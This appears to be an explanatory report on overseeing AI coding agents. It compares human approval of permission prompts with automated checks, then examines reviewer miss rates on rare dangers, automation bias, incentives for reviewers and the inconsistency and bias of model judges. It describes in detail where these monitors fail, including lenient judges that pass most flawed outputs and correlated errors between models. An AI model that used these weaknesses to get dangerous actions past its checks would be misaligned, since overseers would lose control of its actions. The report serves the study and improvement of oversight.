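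A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have caught as many dangerous ones. Real users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were at first nearly six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so indiscriminate blocking does not explain the check's 89%.

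Anthropic also sells the product, and it built the check to block commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, so a test made of clearly dangerous commands suits the check. The gap might have been smaller with subtler dangers, such as a harmless-looking command that conflicts with something the user knows about the project. But the gap is very large. Even if people working on their own code caught five times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would catch only 68%.

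The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, found the result easy to believe, because constant requests to click "OK" are "clearly not going to result in safe behavior". He also pointed out that the check missed 11% of the commands. He asked for independent confirmation of a different claim in the same announcement, about attacks hidden in material that the agent reads.

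The experiment measured people who had fallen into a routine, and a determined reviewer may do far better. Anthropic wrote in March that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's other evidence is that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic concedes that most of the commands are probably safe, but takes so high a rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. The approval rate depends on three things:

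approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + bm

Here b is the share of commands that are dangerous, f is the reviewer's false-alarm rate and m is the miss rate. Suppose 10 commands in 10,000 are dangerous. A reviewer who stops all 10 and refuses 290 harmless commands approves 97%, and so does one who misses all 10 and refuses 300 harmless ones. When b is this small, the miss rate has almost no effect on the approval rate, so nobody can tell from the approval rate how carefully a reviewer is checking.

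Users approved 93% of prompts according to the March post and 97% according to the August one. This increase is hard to interpret for the same reason. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands that anyone would object to.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts a task, compared with 3% of single commands. So they don't simply approve whatever appears on the screen. However, users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach to the task. This is a useful correction, but it doesn't mean they noticed a danger. The two rates can't be compared as measures of vigilance without knowing how many plans and commands deserved rejection.

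The settings users choose are better evidence that they don't want to review each command. By June 2026, 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

### Missing what is rarely there

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for things that are seldom present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

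People miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they want. This differs from the older finding that vigilance fades during a long watch. In those experiments the signal was brief, so a watcher whose attention lapsed had no second chance to see it. In medical screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays in view until the reader moves on. A permission prompt also stays on screen until the user answers it.

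*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) showed that this probably happens to experts at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They added the cases slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half showed cancer.

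The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that colleagues had missed in the clinic. The settings differed in other ways too, since the readers in the session knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the readers less motivated, which would have narrowed the gap between the two miss rates.

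A likely explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something they rarely see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers needed much more evidence before they answered "present", but their ability to tell targets from other items showed no consistent change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Smaller studies reported larger increases in the evidence needed, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished, so the true average increase could be smaller.

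A higher threshold should also reduce false alarms. In the mammogram experiment, the false alarm rate was 27% in the session and 20% in the clinic, a difference that chance could explain. If the radiologists had changed only their threshold, the standard decision model would predict a rate of about 10% in the clinic. With only 50 healthy cases, the measurement is too rough to show whether the threshold was the only cause, so there may be a second one.

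Inattention may explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The participants were members of the public paid £12 to take part online, and they reported their own lapses, so the finding may not apply to radiologists.

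The two explanations suggest different remedies. A reviewer whose threshold is too high needs instructions to be more suspicious, though this will also cause more false alarms, while a reviewer who has stopped paying attention needs a break or less of the work. The same person could easily have both problems in one afternoon.

Feedback can make the threshold worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where observers learned after each search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A programmer who approves hundreds of commands and sees them work gets much the same feedback.

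Dangerous commands also come in many kinds, and each kind is rarer than dangerous commands overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players inspected luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, a psychologist who studied the data, compares this with mammograms, where any one sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer. A reviewer who reliably notices attempts to delete a folder may still overlook an unusual way of sending data out of the company.

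The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of people searching together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was short bursts in which targets were common and observers received feedback, but this also increased false alarms. Since searching in pairs didn't help, a company may not be able to fix careless approval by adding a second approver.

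Alarm fatigue adds to these problems. *Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI* describes it as the dilution of attention by excessive warnings. A permission prompt is a kind of warning, and if one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command, the user sees 999 false alarms for every real one. If a filter removed 95% of the harmless prompts and kept every dangerous one, about one in 51 of the remaining prompts would be a real alarm. That is only 2%, which is still within the range where laboratory observers miss a great deal.

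### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

An agent's proposed command is, in effect, a recommendation to approve it. To reject a bad command, the reviewer has to overrule a system that has been right many times before. People often fail to do this, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2004 study of mammogram reading in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

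*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports a trial that tested whether doctors notice when an AI assistant stops working. The researchers call all 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They read beforehand that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its advice to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three. In the last block, the visual display of the heartbeat also did not match the sound.

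The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They often overruled the system, since always following it in the last block would have scored zero. Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the system's, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline across the blocks. In the second, third and fourth blocks, bad advice pushed assisted accuracy below that unassisted level. In the first block, when the system was working well, the participants scored lower than its 90%.

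A common proposal for keeping reviewers independent is to have them form their own view before they see any advice. In the last block, participants who did this scored 52%, while those who saw the advice first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, the 13-point difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so there is weak evidence that the method does harm and no sign that it helped.

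Participants chose between two answers, and the advice in the last block was always wrong, so anyone who changed an answer to match it gave up a correct one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the machine, because confidence in their own first answers dropped sooner than their trust in it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed this.

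Half of the heart sounds in every block were abnormal, so the trial separates deference from the difficulty of spotting rare targets, while a reviewer of AI actions faces both. The trial's artificial conditions could also have made deference look weaker or stronger than it would be in practice. A system that is wrong every time should be easier to catch than one that fails occasionally. But the collapse took only 40 recordings, and the participants could not examine a patient or order another test.

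### What attention costs

A reviewer could in principle resist all of these tendencies by working harder. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School concluded that the rarer an AI's failures are, the more it costs an employer to motivate someone to look for them. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises it.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version of the argument. Suppose the AI makes an error with probability p. A reviewer who puts in effort e bears a cost c(e) and catches an error, if there is one, with probability q(e). The employer cannot see the effort, so it pays an amount R whenever the final result is correct. The reviewer's expected gain is

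R × [1 − p + p·q(e)] − c(e)

Effort affects the payment only through the term p·q(e), because in all other cases the result was correct anyway. The reviewer therefore increases effort until the extra pay from a little more of it equals the extra cost, which happens when R·p·q′(e) = c′(e), or

R = c′(e) / (p·q′(e))

To keep effort at the same level, the employer has to double R each time p halves.

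Suppose a reviewer values the effort of reading a command properly at 50 cents, and that reading always reveals an error while a glance never does. If one command in ten is bad, a payment of $5 per correct result is enough to make reading worthwhile. If one in 1,000 is bad, the payment must be $500, and the employer has to pay it nearly every time because nearly every result is correct. Yin and colleagues prove that more complex schemes don't solve this problem as long as pay depends only on whether results are correct. Random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers both fail, although under some schemes the necessary payment may grow more slowly than 1/p, where p is the share of commands that are bad.

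The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that their pay can't fall below zero. Real workplaces don't fully meet these assumptions. A conscientious nurse, or an engineer who fears dismissal after a disaster, will check more carefully than the model predicts. Wharton asserts that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but that claim needs to be tested in experiments because the theory can't establish it.

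The same arithmetic applies to a programmer without an employer. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and reading each one takes 50 cents' worth of time, reading them all is worthwhile only if the average disaster costs more than $5,000. Many of the people who approve prompts without reading them may be making a reasonable choice for small projects, but the habit becomes a problem when they carry it over to a system where one mistake costs a hundred times as much.

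When an AI rarely fails, reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people learn from the AI's failures and forget when they have none to deal with. In the model, the more reliable the AI is, the larger the share of cases people must work through themselves to keep their skill. Radiologists would have to work through more than nine cases in ten, which would cancel most of the labour the AI saves. That figure depends on the model's assumed rates of learning and forgetting, and nobody has measured it in a hospital.

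Bastani and Cachon think a company might rationally respond by delaying adoption of the AI, accepting occasional failures without review, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Wharton's summary also recommends systems that are predictably weak at certain tasks, because reviewers then know where to look.

Yin and colleagues propose instead that the employer plant errors in a small share of the work and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer catches. The incentive then depends on how often the employer plants errors rather than how often the AI makes them. In the example above, planting an error in 5% of commands and paying $10 per catch makes reading worthwhile however reliable the AI becomes, at an average cost of 50 cents per command.

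Planted cases would also mean that reviewers see bad commands more often, which should lower their threshold for reporting one. The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. Otherwise they can learn to spot the planted ones, collect the bonuses, and keep approving everything else unread.

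## How consistent automated checks are

Step 3 of the argument, that automated checks are more consistent than reviewers, is true of some checks almost by definition. A fixed rule against deleting folders outside the project blocks the same command on every run. A proof checker, which verifies that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, always accepts the same proofs. Software tests are nearly as consistent, although a test that depends on timing or a network connection can pass and then fail on the same code.

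Model judges don't tire, as the steady catch rate in Anthropic's experiment showed, but they can still give different verdicts on the same case. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At a temperature of 1, the software follows the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. Judges often write out their reasoning before their verdict, so one different word near the start can lead to a different conclusion.

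A judge's verdict on the same output can also change with small numerical differences between runs, the order of the two answers being compared, the wording of the prompt, the rating scale, or the model version. Sampling and numerical differences vary between runs even when the operator changes nothing, so they correspond to occasion noise in a person. The other factors stay fixed until someone changes them, which is more like giving the output to a different reviewer.

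### Asking the same question again

With sampling on, a model's verdicts can vary widely between runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three openly available models three times each on identical prompts and measured self-consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two sets of verdicts. On SummaC, a benchmark where the judge decides whether a summary is faithful to its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, the same models scored 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict on all three MT-Bench runs in only 61% of cases.

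Haldar and Hockenmaier report that switching sampling off, the obvious remedy for inconsistency, makes judges agree less with people. The table shows how well the three judges matched human labels on SummaC, measured as the average of their accuracy on faithful summaries and their accuracy on unfaithful ones.

| Judge | One run, sampling on | Sampling off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
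| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

The loss from switching sampling off is 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the standard deviation between single runs, so it is weak evidence of harm. The evidence that a majority vote helps is stronger, with a gain of 1.2 to 2.5 points. With sampling off, a judge follows one line of reasoning and repeats any mistake in it, while a vote favours the verdict that most lines of reasoning reach. An operator who mainly wants repeatable verdicts may therefore choose different settings from one who wants the most accurate ones.

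*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions, and repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 86% of a model's verdicts matched its own most common verdict on that question. This is a generous measure of self-consistency, because it implies that two single runs agree between 76% and 86% of the time, depending on how the less common verdicts are spread across questions.

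The inconsistency was concentrated in some questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in every run on 8 of the 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10, but each differed from its usual verdict more than 20% of the time on 8 others. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so these judges would probably be more consistent on ordinary material. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the 14% of verdicts that differed from the usual one includes the effect of order as well as sampling.

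Setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o-mini's stray verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. Some variation can remain because computers round numbers as they add them, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. That order can change with how a provider's servers group customers' requests for processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

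Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured the inconsistency that remains under stricter conditions. Four judges compared the same answers ten times each at temperature zero, with the model version and the order of the answers fixed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests, two runs by Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts on only 0.13% of comparisons. The rate was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose to 9.7% on a second benchmark. Ayyagari suggests rounding and server load as causes but did not isolate them. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, so the differences between them may partly reflect how the platform serves each model. The platform may also have reused some stored responses, in which case the true rates of disagreement are higher.

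Most of the variation again came from a minority of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The noise largely cancelled out over thousands of comparisons, and the same models ranked in the top three and top five on every run. That is reassuring for ranking models, but a check that has to approve or block one command doesn't benefit from averaging over others.

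The fingerprint examiners changed roughly one in ten of their correct decisions when they saw the same pair again. Haiku 4.5 was far more consistent than that, but Sonnet 4.5 came close to the examiners' rate on the benchmark where it did worse. The tasks are too different to rank the models against the examiners, but the results show that one model judge can be clearly more consistent than a person while another from the same company may not be.

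### Changing the order, the wording or the scale

When an AI judge compares two answers, swapping their order should not change which one it prefers. *Reliability without Validity* tested this on 17 judges at temperature zero, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept short where possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their verdicts in 2 to 4% of cases, and GPT-5.4 in about 11%. The average was 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers.

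A judge can give almost identical verdicts across repeated runs and still change them when the order of the answers changes. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.99 across repeated runs on MT-Bench, but swapping the order changed its verdict in 19% of cases on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Rerunning the same prompt would not reveal this problem. It mainly affects judges that choose between alternatives, because a check on a single command has no pair of answers to swap.

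Wording affects both kinds of judge. Yagubyan wrote two prompts that asked for the same thing, one with step-by-step instructions. He tried both on ten questions with the two judges, and the preferred answer changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since a judge that is almost evenly split on a question can have a different majority in the next 20 runs.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked six models to score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. After the scores were converted to a common range, each model was fairly consistent across scales on tasks with clear criteria, such as judging how similar two sentences are, but much less consistent on open-ended tasks, such as rating chatbot answers. The models' scores matched those of 12 human raters best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10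 scale.

All three scales allowed fractions, so the number of available categories does not explain the difference. But the models ran at temperature 1, so some of the apparent effect of scale on their consistency may be ordinary variation between runs. An operator who blocks everything above a certain severity score should still choose the threshold again after changing the scale, because doubling the old threshold may not block the same outputs.

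### Replacing the model

Updating an AI judge can change more verdicts than rerunning the same version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) separates the two effects by having the old and new versions of three openly available judges each assess a pool of outputs twice. Two runs of the same version disagreed about which outputs belonged in the top 30%, and changing the version added 12 percentage points of disagreement for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma.

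Disagreement between runs was 2.7% for the new Mistral judge, down from 38% for the old one. An update can therefore make a judge more self-consistent and still change its verdicts. A company that compares this month's block rate with last month's may be measuring the update rather than a change in the AI system's behaviour.

It is hard to predict whether an update will make an automated judge stricter or more lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* found that a more capable DeepSeek model was more lenient than the one it replaced, while a change between two GPT models made verdicts stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to judges that score essays. All five changed how severely the judge marked, which would be called level noise among people, and the direction varied even within one provider's family of models.

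*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that models used to judge whether documents are relevant to a search did not improve consistently from one release to the next. Some model families improved steadily, while others fluctuated.

Operators can avoid these shifts by staying on one version, but only while the provider offers it. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version as a judge, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. The practical safeguard is to keep a fixed set of cases and run the old and new judges on all of them before switching.

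### Comparing model judges with people: the SAGE study

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test that applies the same two measures to models and people. It doesn't require known correct answers because it only checks whether a judge's verdicts contradict each other.

SAGE has 650 questions, drawn from an existing benchmark and real conversations with chatbots, with six answers to each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders and chooses the better answer or a tie, which makes 30 judgements per question and 19,500 in all. In the easy set, the answers come from six models that range from strong to weak. In the hard set, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality.

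The first measure is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places. If it prefers answer A when A comes first, it should still prefer A when A comes second. A change from a win to a tie also counts as a reversal. A judge that picked at random and never called a tie would score 50%.

The second measure is the smallest number of the 30 judgements on a question that someone would have to change to make them all fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever order each pair is shown in. The judge has no reversals, but no ranking fits its preferences. Changing the verdict on one of the three pairs fixes this, and because each pair is judged in both orders, the score is 2.

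Feng and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose models. The table shows four of them alongside the human results.

| Judge | Reversals, easy set | Reversals, hard set | Changes needed, easy set | Changes needed, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% | 1.33 | 4.35 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |
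| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Seven of the 13 models had fewer reversals than people on the easy set, but only three did on the hard set, one of them by a tenth of a percentage point. Feng and colleagues write in their summary that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Their detailed results show that rate for Gemini but almost 44% for GPT-5-Chat.

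The two measures overlap heavily because every reversed pair needs at least one change, which makes the number of reversed pairs the minimum second score. Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed 25% of the 15 hard pairs, or 3.75 per question, and needed 4.08 changes. That leaves only about 0.3 changes per question for contradictions between pairs, such as the circle of preferences above. The best model's main weakness was therefore reversing its choice when a pair was shown in the other order.

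Reversals between nearly equal answers may also do little harm. If two answers are equally good, either preference is defensible, and the judge's only error is not declaring a tie. The hard set is more relevant to training, where developers use a judge to pick the best of several similar answers from one model, than to checks for clearly dangerous actions.

### What the human figure measures

The human results come from 20 graduate-level students who judged a sample of 50 questions. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that none could rely on remembering their first verdict. The study therefore compares agreement among people with the self-consistency of a model, because a human "reversal" is a disagreement between two students, whereas a model's reversal is one judge contradicting itself.

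This makes people look less consistent than they would in a fair comparison, because two people have lasting differences that don't affect one person judging twice. On prints from different fingers, the fingerprint examiners disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as with each other. If the same ratio held for the students, each would reverse about 23% of the hard pairs and 10% of the easy ones, compared with 25% and 7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ratio comes from a very different task, so this is only a rough guess, but the best model's lead on the hard set could disappear.

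The ranking measure has a similar problem. On the hard set, people's verdicts needed 6.52 changes, about 1.5 more than their reversals alone would require. But pooling verdicts from people who each have a coherent ranking can produce a circle of preferences, for example if one prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The extra 1.5 changes therefore don't show that any individual student was incoherent.

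Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. Their data support the narrower claim that if two students disagree on a third of close pairs, a single student's preference is a poor standard for those pairs, whatever the reason they disagree. The data do not show that a model judge is more consistent than a person.

A fair test of self-consistency would show one person the same pair in both orders, weeks apart and with other work in between, and compare the result with one model judging both orders. A test of agreement would compare agreement between two people with agreement between two different models. People and models would need to judge the same questions, but the SAGE figures cover all 650 questions for models and 50 for people. Each judge should also see some pairs twice in the same order, to separate the effect of order from ordinary changes of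 mind.

On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that people agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.48. When three models each judged the same items repeatedly, their alphas were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, so two of them were only slightly more consistent with themselves than different people were with each other. The human labels include no repeated judgements by the same person, so there is no matching figure for how consistent people are with themselves.

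Yagubyan found that the two OpenAI models' most common verdicts matched on 22 of 29 questions (76%, kappa 0.51). With so few questions, the true rate could be from about 58% to 88%. In earlier figures that Yagubyan quotes, people agreed with each other 81% of the time on MT-Bench and 66% on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. On that evidence, two models agree about as often as two people do, although the questions were different.

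Li and colleagues come closest to a fair test of agreement, because their 12 human raters and six models scored the same 150 items. Both groups were internally consistent on tasks with clear criteria. On open-ended tasks, agreement among the models dropped sharply, while the human raters stayed more consistent. Part of the humans' advantage may come from averaging over 12 raters rather than six.

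### Making model judges more consistent

Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency they found to judges applying different criteria to different pairs. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric (a set of grading criteria) for each question and apply it to all 15 pairs. Reversals fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge that reversed itself on 40% of pairs would still do so on about 34%.

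Panels of three models helped less. A panel of strong models had 7% fewer reversals than its best member on the easy set and 2% fewer on the hard set. For a panel of weaker models, the reductions were 13% and 4%. Having several copies of one model debate before deciding mostly increased reversals. For the smaller of the two models tested, debate raised reversals on the easy set from 13% to 33%. For the larger one, debate also raised reversals on the easy set but lowered them on the hard set from 65% to 52%.

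Longer reasoning made gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, slightly more consistent. Removing the written explanation generally made judges less consistent, although a few of the stronger models performed well without it on the hard set. Specialised training had larger effects. Five of six small models trained as judges had 21 to 35% fewer reversals on the hard set than the models they were built from, and the sixth had 10% more. But the best of the six still reversed its judgement on 44% of pairs, far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did without specialised training, so choosing a stronger model improved consistency more than training a weak one.

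Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs reduces the effect of random variation. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the judge's 50-run majority 87% of the time, compared with 90% for a majority of three runs and 95% for a majority of 11. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%. More runs only make it easier to identify the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

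Eleven calls for every action would be slow and expensive, so an operator might use the extra votes only where the judge's verdict is likely to change. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) suggests a way to find some of these cases. For all four judges tested, a simple classifier using the judge's internal activations from one comparison could predict, better than chance, whether swapping the answers would change the verdict. This requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models do not usually give.

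The models of late 2026 may need less of this help, but some studies that use them as judges cannot show whether they do. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each assess a case independently, and GPT-6 Astra settles any disagreement. This gives some protection against random errors, because one judge's stray verdict sends the case to a fourth model instead of deciding it. However, the researchers kept only one valid verdict per judge for each case, so their data cannot show how often any of the three would have given a different verdict on a second run.

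## Why a consistent check can still be wrong

A program that approves every command an AI agent proposes is perfectly consistent. It gives the same verdict however often an operator reruns it or rewords the prompt, but it never stops anything. Measurement theory would call this program reliable, because repeating the check gives the same result, but not valid, because the result doesn't reflect what the tester wants to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. It argues that research on model judges has concentrated on reliability and neglected validity.

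Some real judges approve almost everything. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had sorted the feedback from six of the models into valid and invalid. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, while a program that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

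A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19% of the invalid feedback, because they all leaned towards approval. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges rejected caught 31%, while still passing 95.5% of the valid feedback. The newest of these judges date from 2025, and a model judge can be much stricter. Anthropic's command check, for example, blocked 89% of dangerous commands. But an operator who measured only self-consistency could not tell the strict check from the lenient one.

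### Bias survives averaging

The equation from the first section, mean squared error = bias² + noise², shows how much consistency reduces error. Suppose a person scores the severity of AI outputs half a point too high on average, with noise of 2 points, while a machine scores them 2 points too high on average, with noise of 0.2 points.

| | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
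| One machine | 4.00 | 0.04 | 4.04 |
| Average of nine independent people | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Average of nine copies of the machine | 4.00 | 0.04 or less | about 4.0 |

One machine is slightly more accurate than one person, even though its bias is four times as large. Averaging the judgements of nine people divides their squared noise by nine, but averaging nine copies of the machine removes almost none of its error. This machine is therefore a slightly better choice for an operator who can collect only one judgement per command, while people are much better if the operator can use nine of them per test case.

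That ranking depends on the people's errors being independent. If the noise of any two members of a panel of k correlates at ρ, the panel reduces noise only as much as this number of independent members would:

effective panel size = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, nine people are worth 2.6 independent ones, and their mean squared error rises from 0.69 to 1.76.

The table also assumes that the machine makes the same error on every case. A real judge may have an average bias of zero because it is too strict about shell scripts and too lenient about emails. Rerunning it won't remove those errors, because it repeats them each time. Using different judges helps only if their weaknesses differ.

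### High self-consistency, low accuracy

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured two model judges' self-consistency and their agreement with people on the same material. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the two judges, both small enough to run on a local computer, scored each answer three times.

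| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the people's average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the people's average | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average bias | 23.0 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. Subtracting 23 points from each of Llama's scores would remove its average bias but leave the correlation at 0.275, so Llama would still rank the answers poorly. The two judges also correlated more with each other (0.53) than either did with the people.

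Tiwari reports a reliability of 0.996 for the average of nine people's scores, which implies about 0.965 for one person by the Spearman–Brown formula. This is still far more agreement than conference reviewers or AI safety researchers showed, perhaps because many of GPT-2's answers were plainly bad. The judges are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the gap may be much smaller for current checks.

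Typed decision models, a newer kind of judge, are also consistent but biased. They return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight of them by making changes that should not affect a verdict, such as adding a fake citation to the worse of two answers. To separate bias from noise, they also sent the unchanged prompts twice. For example, if the citation changed 12% of verdicts and repetition changed 4%, they would count the 8-percentage-point difference as bias.

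The decision models were more consistent than ordinary model judges from 2026, but also more biased. Each decision model was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The method can find only the biases that a tester thinks to look for.

### Different models, the same mistakes

A panel made up of copies of one model adds little to a single copy's judgment. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made of a single Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 within MiniMax juries. By the formula above, nine Qwen3 judges would be equivalent to about 1.05 independent judges, and nine MiniMax judges to about 1.4.

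Using a different model as the checker would help more if models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

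Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which is evidence against the explanation that strong models make similar mistakes because they fail only on the trickiest questions. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models that make mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

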